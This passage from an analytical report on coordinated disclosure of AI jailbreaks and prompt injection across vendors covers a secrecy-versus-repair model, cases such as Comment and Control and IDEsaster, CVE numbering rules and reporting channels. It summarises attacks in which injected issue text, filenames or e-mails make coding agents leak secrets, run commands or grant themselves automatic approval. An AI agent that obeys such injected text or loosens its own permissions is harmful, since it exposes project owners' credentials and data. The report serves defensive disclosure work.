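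Strict terms may also cause the disclosures they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Hacker News users criticised OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5, partly because participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One user was interested in the work but called an agreement in this area "a lot to ask". Others publish their jailbreaks on X. A few forum comments don't establish how many skilled people stay away, and those who want attention might publish under any terms. But a confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it, so terms that drive researchers away don't keep their discoveries secret.

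### How long a shared secret might last

Telling more vendors about a technique lets more of them defend against it, but also makes a leak more likely. A simple model can illustrate this trade-off, using assumed numbers rather than estimates for any real jailbreak.

Suppose ten vendors receive a report on the same day and work independently, each taking 30 days on average. Suppose also that an unfinished vendor is equally likely to finish on any given day, however long it has been working. Repair times then follow an exponential distribution. With ten vendors at work, the first finishes after an average of 30/10 = 3 days. The second takes another 30/9 days, and so on, until the last vendor takes a further 30 days by itself. For *n* vendors with an average repair time of *t* days, the average time until the last one finishes is

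T = t(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

With ten vendors, the average time until all of them finish is about 88 days, almost three times as long as with one. That is just within a 90-day embargo, but all ten would finish by day 90 only about 60% of the time.

Project Zero's record allows another estimate that doesn't assume an exponential distribution. Since the team introduced extensions in February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. If ten vendors each had the same chances independently, all ten would meet the 90-day deadline about 19% of the time and the extended deadline about 73% of the time. These flaws were in conventional software, and vendors probably planned their work around the deadline. But the calculation shows that even when each vendor is likely to meet a deadline, at least one in a group can often miss it.

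Now suppose that outsiders rediscover the technique at a constant rate *r*. The probability that it stays secret for T days is exp(−rT). Each vendor that knows the technique may also leak it, at a rate *l*, so the probability becomes

exp(−(r + nl)T)

The table shows results for ten vendors over 88 days. CERT/CC cites the 22% rate for Android flaws. The 15% rate is an assumption for a flaw that is somewhat harder to find, and the 30-day figure is for a jailbreak that many people might think of. The last column uses an assumed 1% chance, for each vendor, of leaking the technique in any 30-day period.

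| Rediscovery by outsiders | Stays secret with no leaks | Stays secret with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 96% | 72% |
| 22% a year | 94% | 70% |
| After 30 days on average | 5% | 4% |

Leaking a technique matters a lot if outsiders rarely find it, but hardly at all if they find it quickly. Google Project Zero has seen a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include when people share reports under embargo, so it usually declines to share its reports with third parties. This caution makes most sense for the techniques in the first two rows. For those in the third row, keeping the group small would mostly delay fixes, because attackers would probably learn the techniques anyway.

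The row that best describes jailbreaks depends on the technique and on how well vendors protect their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. This suggests that rediscovery could be fast for poorly protected models. But finding many jailbreaks is different from finding the same one twice, and a rate for software flaws may be a poor guide to either.

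Keeping a jailbreak secret offers little protection against skilled people if they can develop an equally effective one within hours, as UK AISI did for GPT-5.5. This is true even if the original is rarely rediscovered. Secrecy can still protect against people who rely on copying. A long embargo is therefore easiest to justify when the likely attackers are dangerous but unskilled and the model has no other widely known jailbreaks.

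Telling only one vendor is also risky under this model. With the 22% annual rediscovery rate and the same assumed leak rate, a technique known to one vendor has about a 31% chance of getting out within a year, and the other nine products would probably still be vulnerable when it did. With all ten vendors informed, the chance is 30% over the 88-day embargo, but many of them would probably have a fix by the time the technique got out, and usually at least nine would by day 88. The similarity between the two percentages depends on the assumed leak rate.

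Faster repair could help more than tighter secrecy. Sangfor can retrain its classifier within a day of collecting examples. If all ten vendors took one day on average, the last would finish after about three days. If outsiders took 30 days on average to rediscover the technique, it would then have about a 91% chance of staying secret until every vendor had a fix, ignoring leaks. Confirming the report and testing the fix would take extra time, and a repair would not count as finished if the fix failed against variants.

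Telling developers before deployers could reduce the number of people who know about the technique. In the earlier illustration, 12 deployers each have one product, built on models from three developers. If all 15 companies received the report at once and each needed 30 days on average to finish its fix, the last would finish after about 100 days. With the 22% annual rediscovery rate and the same leak rate, the technique would have a 57% chance of staying secret for that long. If only the three developers received the report, the last would finish after 55 days on average, and the chance would be 91%. But this works only if the developers' fixes protect the deployers' products. If a deployer could stop a prompt injection in an afternoon by adding a confirmation step, waiting 55 days to tell that deployer would needlessly leave its users exposed.

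## What happened when researchers reported vendor by vendor

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers reported a technique or a family of related techniques to multiple vendors, then published the replies. Most cases concern coding agents, which read a project's files and discussions, write code and run commands. Outsiders can often add text to a public project, and the agent may have access to passwords or keys.

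### A month of reports in August 2025

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published 29 posts about AI agents in August 2025. *Wrap Up*, the overview on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 15 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. According to his post *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, and he reported them all to the vendors. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days.

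The same few methods recur across products. In most of the attacks, text from an outsider makes the agent send out private data, run commands or change its own settings. Rehberger got Amp and GitHub Copilot to give themselves more freedom to act by editing a settings file. He got Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer to leak secrets through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Instructions written in invisible characters worked on Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf.

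Public records of these shared methods are uneven. Rehberger's titles include CVE numbers for the settings flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) and the DNS leak in Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284), but not for the matching flaws in Amp and Amazon Q Developer, which may have numbers that the titles omit. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, gives a CVE number for a Cursor flaw that the overview lists without one.

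Willison also found "an alarming number of cases" in which vendors had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. He thought that in most of them a fix would have made the tool much less useful. That is plausible for an agent like Devin, which works by itself and needs to run commands and use the internet, but less convincing for narrower flaws. An agent loses little, for example, if it can't change its own permissions. All three posts about Amp describe flaws that its vendor had fixed, including the settings flaw.

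### IDEsaster

In December 2025 Ari Marzouk published the results of a six-month study of AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program for writing and testing code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he had disclosed more than 30 flaws in Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline and other tools, and that 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers. Marzouk said he was most surprised that several "universal attack chains" worked on every AI IDE he tested.

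The attacks combined prompt injection with ordinary editor features. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* explains that these features are much older than the agents. A feature that was safe when only a person could use it may become dangerous when an agent can use it on an attacker's instructions. Each vendor can limit what its own agent does with such a feature, so per-instance reporting suited these flaws better than it would have suited a general weakness in language models.

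If each CVE number covers one flaw, at least seven of Marzouk's flaws had no number. This is still a much fuller public record than most multi-vendor reports have produced, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro, also issued its own advisories. But Marzouk used the same attack chains on many products, so the 24 numbers don't represent 24 unrelated discoveries.

### Comment and Control

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects. A project can use it to start an AI agent whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in issues, pull requests and comments could make such agents from three vendors reveal a project's access keys. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, started with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then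 worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

Not every project that used these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, although some owners change this. The Copilot attack also required someone on the project to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but that person could not see the hidden instructions.

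Anthropic rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.4, and paid $100. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command Guan had used, and added security advice to the documentation. Google accepted the report on its agent and paid $1,337. Its fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, was to add instructions to the agent's system prompt, and the agent kept the same tools.

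GitHub first closed the report, saying that the flaw was a known issue without significant risk and that staff could not reproduce it. Guan then examined Copilot's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep such credentials from the agent, which suggested that GitHub had not meant to expose them. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It described the flaw as "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict access further.

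GitHub may have known that credentials were exposed inside the system without knowing that an outsider could get them out. That would explain why it called the issue known but failed to reproduce the attack. A vendor's knowledge of a general weakness is a poor reason to close a report about a specific way to exploit it.

The three payments came to $1,937. Anthropic reported the highest severity but paid the least, perhaps because it regarded resistance to prompt injection as outside the tool's design. That position is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose, which is to review proposed changes. The tool has to read text from the people who propose them, and in a public project many of those people are strangers.

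The fixes also seem narrow. Guan writes that a different command could achieve the same result on Claude Code Security Review, but he told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix. He recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets it needs for its job.

None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Users of older versions might therefore not have known they were at risk. The fixes weren't entirely secret, since Guan could point to Anthropic's code change and new documentation, but the owner of an affected project would have had to notice these without an alert.

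Guan calls his work the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across three major AI agents. Marzouk had already reported attack chains that worked on every tool in his study, so whether Guan was first depends on what counts as a pattern and as a major agent. Guan documented unusually well how differently three companies handled similar findings.

### Related findings later in 2026

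Microsoft found a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general tool than Security Review. It could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May 2026, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*. Guan had warned in his post 20 days earlier that the pattern probably applied to any agent with access to untrusted text, powerful tools and secrets.

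A researcher known as RyotaK also reported problems with the same tool. The trackr.live blog post *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* says that neither his finding nor Microsoft's received a CVE number. It advises users to update both Claude Code and the separate GitHub Action, because updating only one leaves part of the problem in place. Some example configurations supplied with the tool had also let anyone start the agent, and a project that copied one may still have the unsafe setting after both updates.

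GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, responded differently to similar exposures of credentials. GitHub called the one in Copilot's running environment a known limitation. Microsoft's threat researchers publicly warned about the one in Anthropic's tool, and Anthropic released a new version to correct it. One product may have needed more work to fix than the other, but users of either would reasonably want to know about the danger.

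At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated related flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow. SC Media reported that the Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reported that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own projects with the agents in their default configurations. This weakens the argument that such attacks work only on customers who choose unsafe settings. If the companies that build these agents did not configure them safely for their own use, their customers are unlikely to do much better.

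### Different answers to similar reports

GitHub also rejected a report about Copilot Chat outright. The security company Tenable had found that a filename in a project could carry a prompt injection. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that the company asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025 and got a reply on 15 July, when it tried again through HackerOne. GitHub decided the problem was not a security issue because Workspace Trust should deal with it. That feature asks users whether they trust a project before the editor enables its riskier functions.

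| Product | Reported by | Vendor's position | What the vendor changed | Payment | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Guan | Critical, but the tool was not designed to resist prompt injection | Blocked one command and added advice | $100 | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | Guan and colleagues | Accepted the report | Added instructions to the system prompt | $1,337 | None |
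| GitHub Copilot Agent | Guan and colleagues | Known architectural limitation | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 | None |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Microsoft | Treated it as a flaw to fix | Released a new version | – | None, according to trackr.live |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Tenable | Not a security issue | Nothing | – | – |

Rehberger's attack on Copilot's settings received a CVE number, while Tenable's attack received no fix, although both began with prompt injection in a version of Copilot. The difference is probably due to what the user had to do. Rehberger's attack switched on automatic approval, after which the agent could run commands without asking. Tenable's attack could require the victim to approve one or more actions. A vendor can reasonably rate an attack lower if the user has several chances to stop it, but the attack can still do harm, because people who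 approve an agent's requests all day may stop reading them closely.

Who chose the unsafe setting also matters under the CVE Program's current rules. A numbering authority should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or leads to surprising security behaviour, but should not treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as one. Meged's attacks on default configurations would therefore have a stronger claim to CVE numbers than attacks on projects whose owners had knowingly removed a protection.

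Vendors were most willing to make small changes that kept a product's main functions, such as blocking a command or stopping an agent from editing its settings. They were less willing to separate an agent from the outside text, tools and secrets that made it useful. Reporting each instance separately can therefore lead to many fixes while every product keeps the combination that makes the technique work.

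### What the researchers had to repeat

Reporting the pattern to a second vendor took almost as much work as reporting it to the first, because Guan and his colleagues had to work out how each agent took in text, build an attack for it and show what the attack could steal. They reported to Anthropic and GitHub through HackerOne and to Google through its own programme. trackr.live dates the Anthropic case to November 2025 and the Copilot case to March 2026. Although Anthropic had known about the pattern for months by then, GitHub still closed the report and kept it closed until Guan had analysed its code.

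Testing can also cost money. Rehberger spent $500 to test Devin for prompt injection, according to the title of one of his posts, which is as much as GitHub paid for the whole Copilot report. He may have had reasons besides the bounties, including publicity, but a researcher without a budget would have had to skip such products.

Some of the repeated work produced information that a single shared report would not have included. Unlike the other two agents, Copilot removed credentials from its environment, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections, but Guan got past all three protections. If GitHub had received only a description of the attack on Claude Code, it might have concluded that its extra protections were enough. A shared warning could have spared Guan the argument over whether the pattern was dangerous, but someone would still have had to test each product.

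Two researchers may do the same work without knowing it. For example, Rehberger's series included a conventional error in how an Anthropic tool checked file locations, which Elad Beber had reported independently.

### Why the public cases are not typical

Published cases probably involve disputes more often than ordinary ones do. A researcher whose report leads to a quick fix has less to complain about, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from describing the case. Rehberger also chose cases partly to put pressure on vendors. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that the project aimed to draw attention to both unresponsive vendors and flaws that vendors had fixed. Tenable and Novee sell security products or services and benefit from attention to dramatic findings.

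These cases therefore can't show how often vendors refuse to fix a shared technique. But vendors may respond very differently to similar reports, as they did to Guan's three, which came from largely the same people and described the same pattern. The cases also leave out most jailbreaks. Many programmes exclude jailbreaks without assessing them, so a researcher who reports the same jailbreak to eight vendors may have no decisions to compare.

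### How CVE numbers count a shared flaw

Vendors' choices partly explain the uneven numbers in these cases, but the CVE catalogue also has no simple way to record one technique in many products. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority should assign separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one number; otherwise, each should have its own. The curl flaw therefore has one number even though many applications contain the library. Guan's three agents are separate products from separate vendors, so they would probably need three.

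Under the rules, an authority should assign one number if it isn't sure whether two issues need separate fixes, but different numbers if it isn't sure whether two products share the vulnerable code. Uncertainty therefore tends to reduce the count for flaws within a product and increase it for a technique that affects several products.

Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow a shared specification. If the function or specification can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it cannot, the authority must assign a single number. This works well for a badly designed communications protocol, where every product that follows the specification correctly has the same flaw.

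Whether a language model can be used securely depends on what "secure" means. No known method makes a model completely separate instructions from data, which would favour a single number. But a deployer can use the model without giving it dangerous tools or valuable secrets, which would favour a separate number for each agent that has them. The authority should also assign separate numbers if it can't tell whether the model can be used securely, so separate numbers are more likely.

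The technique in the earlier illustration, which works in 12 products built on four models, could therefore get 12 numbers. If the authorities placed the flaw in the models instead, they would probably assign up to four, since models from different developers don't obviously share code. A reader couldn't tell from either count that there was only one technique.

### When a hosted product gets an entry

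Numbering authorities must not refuse a number solely because of the type of technology, and this rule covers cloud products as well as AI. But they also must not assign a number to a flaw they don't intend to make public, unless someone else has published it or is expected to. A vendor that quietly fixes a minor flaw on its own servers may therefore create no record. The rules recommend publication if a flaw could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act or assess their own risk.

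Comment and Control seems to meet the second condition, because project owners had to check their settings and might have had to update their software. A broad reading of the condition could also cover other vendors, which need to assess whether the same technique works on their products. A vendor could reply that the rule concerns only the risk from its own flaw, and that rivals' products have their own flaws. The rule would then not require a company to publish for its competitors' benefit.

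The current version of the rules took effect after all of the cases above, and changes don't alter existing assignments. But someone could still request CVE numbers for Guan's findings. Because the findings are public, the most appropriate numbering authority, usually the vendor, would have 72 hours to respond. If it refused or didn't respond, an organisation that supervises numbering authorities would have to decide whether the flaw was a vulnerability. For an unpublished flaw that a vendor doesn't consider a vulnerability, the researcher has to use a dispute procedure instead. If a vendor is unwilling to assign a CVE number, a researcher may therefore find it easier to get one after publishing.

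Researchers at Aim Security found that an e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a hosted assistant for office work, leak data without a click by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers and published a CVE entry for it, CVE-2025-32711, in June 2025, even though customers had nothing to install. By contrast, owners of projects that used Guan's three agents may have needed to act but had no CVE entries to find.

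### What a reader of the catalogue can find out

EchoLeak's entry records a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose information. Customers can use it to check whether a named product was affected, but the developer of another e-mail assistant can't learn from it whether anyone tried the same attack on their product. The rules don't require anyone to test competing products before publishing a record.

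CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, covers the wider problem in CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The entry describes products that build prompts from outside text in a way that stops the model distinguishing that text from the developer's instructions. Developers can learn from it how prompt injection arises and what kinds of defence to consider. But it covers attacks as different as EchoLeak, Rehberger's settings attack and Comment and Control, so it doesn't identify any of these techniques individually.

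Searching for every CVE record that cites CWE-1427 would miss some related cases, because the CVE Program recommends CWE classification but doesn't require it, and a record can cite other weakness types. For example, if a prompt injection makes an agent run a command, the authority might classify the flaw as command injection. The search would also miss Guan's three findings, which have no CVE records.

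The rules partly address this, since authorities should explain how CVE entries relate to each other when that helps clarify their decisions. They can do so in a record's description or references, so each of Marzouk's 24 entries could point to the others that used the same attack chain. But the vendors would first have to know that they had received reports of the same technique, and when the reports are separate, often only the researcher knows that.

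## Channels that send one report to many vendors

A coordinator can notify every vendor affected by a technique and tell each one that the others have the same problem. CERT/CC has done this for two jailbreaks. Other channels now include a routing tool for AI flaws, an agreement between large developers, a US government clearinghouse and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for many companies' models. The channels differ in who may report, who hears about the report, who sets the timing, what the public learns and who pays.

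### CERT/CC's handling of two jailbreaks

David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported one of the two jailbreaks in vulnerability note VU#667211. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) combined their reports into one case and notified the vendors itself. It says it contacted Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note doesn't explain the differences. CERT/CC may have learned only later that Meta's and X's products were vulnerable.

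Microsoft has no vendor entry, although the note lists Copilot as vulnerable to both jailbreaks. A reader can't tell whether anyone warned the company.

DeepSeek replied after three weeks, and its entry is the only one of the seven in CERT/CC's note that contains a statement. CERT/CC wrote in a line on solutions that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but a company that had built a product on one of the other six vendors' models could not learn from the note whether that vendor had fixed anything.

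CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. The developers' draft severity scales don't account for how many systems a jailbreak works on.

Anyone can report a flaw through CERT/CC's Vulnerability Reporting Form, under a pseudonym if they like. CERT/CC gives the reporter's contact details to vendors and credits the reporter in publications unless asked not to. Reporters enter a product and version, and can include several vulnerabilities in one submission if they affect the same product. This is awkward for a technique that works across products, because the reporter would have to list the other products in the free-text description.

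CERT/CC runs its cases on a platform called VINCE, where it aims to reply within three days. It warns that vendors need a VINCE account to see reports or take part in a case, and that reporters need one to message vendors or follow progress.

CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC's site, planned to launch VINCE-NT, its own successor to VINCE, on 17 September 2026. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT. CERT/CC will keep VINCE, so a finder who wants help from both organisations may have to report twice.

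CERT/CC can't make a vendor reply or fix anything, but it can publish without the vendor's cooperation, as it did here. Under a private programme with a confidentiality agreement, by contrast, a vendor can keep a finding secret indefinitely by not replying.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that lets a finder write one report and send it to many organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

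To design the tool, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations, incident databases and others. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and three systems let reporters stay anonymous. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

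Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the model's version and how the reporter reached the model, for example through its website or another company's product. For a transferable technique, these details could help show whether a fix belongs in the model or in a particular product.

In the survey, eight of the 12 systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, count as coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the count is a poor measure of how often one developer warns another.

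From June to August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, four for coordination bodies and three for bug bounty platforms. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could deliberately misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports involving such material, because even possessing it can be illegal, and directs those who try to submit them to the appropriate authorities.

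FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the finished report or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. It preselects recipients based on the systems the report names. Someone who has tested a jailbreak only on Claude would probably name only Claude, so the tool would be unlikely to suggest Google or Mistral. FLARE-AI removes the work of sending reports, but the reporter still has to find out which vendors need one.

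CERT/CC could do part of that work. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a link from FLARE-AI to VINCE, where CERT/CC and an AI security team at its parent institute review incoming reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute, says that reporters usually don't check whether other vendors share a weakness, and that her colleagues can examine several platforms. They can also issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. For most jailbreaks, a note seems more likely than a CVE number because of the CVE Program's rule on imperfect detection techniques.

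FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demo. Anyone could fill in the form and download a report, but the tool delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that it was still at an early stage and depended on developers being willing to take part. The route into CERT/CC is the best documented, but it is unclear which developers accept reports directly. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the tool increases reporting or improves coordination.

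FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't manage an embargo. If a finder sends a report directly to eight developers, each may ask for a different publication date, whereas CERT/CC can negotiate one date with all of them. Going through CERT/CC is slower to start, because it must first review the report and find the right contacts, but it keeps the first vendor's fix from exposing the other vendors' users.

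### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

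In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for requests that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared, how many companies had contributed or how many fixes had followed. A "jailbreak repository" could contain a thousand variants of an obsolete prompt or a few techniques that work on every current model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's request for usage figures is therefore reasonable, and the Forum could publish totals without revealing any technique.

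Anthropic can use the Forum's channel to pass on a jailbreak that a researcher in its biology programme may not be free to share. The channel reaches only members, although the Forum planned a pilot with other companies that develop frontier models.

In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. This suggests its members still see legal or commercial reasons to withhold some information.

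### 0DIN as a commercial broker

A finder can report a technique to 0DIN once, without asking each vendor whether it accepts jailbreak reports. But finders can't stay anonymous, and 0DIN decides when to publish.

Longpre and colleagues include 0DIN among the systems that coordinate with other organisations, but 0DIN's public list does not show when it notified vendors. Each entry has a general description, a severity grade and a score. CERT/CC's note includes a notification date for each of seven companies, so outsiders can see which had less time to respond.

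The order of notification matters because a subscriber can use early notice to protect its own systems, while a developer can protect everyone who uses its model. If subscribers hear first, more people know about the technique while most users are still exposed. 0DIN could address this concern by including in its public entries the date it notified each developer.

0DIN's terms also differ from those of many vendors. It labels all ten jailbreaks in a March 2026 copy of the list as "Prompt Injection". A recipient that sorted reports by this label might send a jailbreak to the wrong team or apply the wrong rules to it. Longpre and colleagues found similar mismatches across the systems they surveyed. They based FLARE-AI's flaw categories partly on OWASP's widely used lists of AI security problems.

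### The US government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with other agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The clearinghouse has to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, validate what it finds, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. Companies take part voluntarily.

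The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (CNN, 2026), an official said it would prevent organisations from wasting resources on scanning for and fixing the same vulnerabilities. The White House declined to name the companies involved. At launch, it also had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

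In August, CISA gave more detail about Gold Eagle, which screens reports, removes duplicates, and then opens a case in VINCE for each report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A law firm's alert, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, also says Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendors and the reporter to publish at the same time, which would suit a technique that affects many products.

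How Gold Eagle handles duplicates will matter for such techniques. Suppose it receives three reports of the Comment and Control pattern, one for each affected coding agent. If it discarded two as duplicates, two vendors might never hear of the problem. If it linked all three, the vendors and CISA could see that the reports describe the same method, a connection often missing from separate CVE records.

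Gold Eagle seems suited to flaws like Comment and Control, where an agent leaks credentials and its vendor can change the software. It seems less suited to a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) similarly excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life and health, from its guidance on sharing information with the agency, and leaves them to each organisation's own procedures. The federal channels may therefore separate prompt injection from jailbreaks, as vendors' bounty programmes do. The separation isn't absolute, since CERT/CC accepted the 2025 jailbreaks.

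Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse that accepts jailbreaks

Longpre and Appel had called for a coordination centre to route reports to all affected developers, and FLARE-AI provides part of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party organisation to do more by accepting reports all year, checking submitters' identities and grading each jailbreak on a common scale. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo.

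During the embargo, the organisation would help developers share defences, for example by hosting datasets for training classifiers. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty funded by the participating developers and help the finder publish with credit. It would also publish statistics on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

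A clearinghouse would settle who collects the money when several companies share the cost of a bounty for one technique, and it would give outsiders the figures the Forum doesn't publish. But developers would fund the bounties and help write the grading scale, so a company that disliked its grades could threaten to leave. The identity checks would also exclude people who want to stay anonymous, though the clearinghouse could accept their reports without paying them.

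CNAS proposes a government process run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA. Staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models "across the ecosystem" and rate the risk. They would also coordinate information within the government and authorise public disclosure.

For a transferable technique, the tests on other models are the most useful part of the CNAS proposal. FLARE-AI relies on the finder to name the affected systems, and most finders lack the time, money or permission to test all of them. CNAS doesn't list notifying the other affected developers as a step, but it does propose monthly meetings with developers to compare the current state of attack and defence. Those meetings could spread general knowledge, but developers could wait as long as a month to hear about a jailbreak that someone is already using.

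Government control of the process could also discourage reports. In the Fable case, a report to officials led within a day to an order that took two models offline. CNAS wants a standing process partly to make such responses more predictable, but a developer may still hesitate to report a flaw in its own product to a government that can restrict that product. Some foreign researchers may also be reluctant to give a working jailbreak to the NSA because it is an intelligence agency.

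The existing and proposed channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Who can report | Who hears about it | Who sets the timing | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone, under a pseudonym if they wish | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts | CERT/CC, in consultation with the parties | A general description, with notice dates and any vendor statements |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Recipients the reporter selects, where delivery works | The reporter and each recipient, or a coordinator | Nothing from FLARE-AI itself |
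| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | General progress updates |
| 0DIN | Anyone willing to identify themselves | Subscribers before the public; timing for vendors unclear | 0DIN | A general description, severity and score |
| Gold Eagle | Government and industry | Affected vendors, through VINCE | CISA's disclosure programme | Flaws disclosed through VINCE |
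| Proposed independent clearinghouse | Anyone who passes an identity check | All affected developers and relevant government bodies at once | The clearinghouse, under a limited embargo | The finder's account and overall statistics |
| Proposed CAISI and NSA process | Not specified | Government agencies | CAISI and the NSA | Whatever they authorise |

0DIN pays finders, and the independent clearinghouse would too. Finders who use the other channels would usually have to seek payment from individual vendors, and they could lose a bounty by sharing the technique through the channel first. Vendors could prevent this by treating a report to a recognised coordinator as a report to them, made on the day the coordinator received it.

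### What the law requires

Participation in most of these channels is voluntary, but some laws require organisations to be ready to receive reports. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure processes, and that the NIS 2 Directive requires the same of operators of critical infrastructure. In the United States, civilian federal agencies and federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies.

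Rules that require a reporting channel could help with the many AI vendors that don't have one. But such rules don't by themselves require a company to accept jailbreak reports, or to warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

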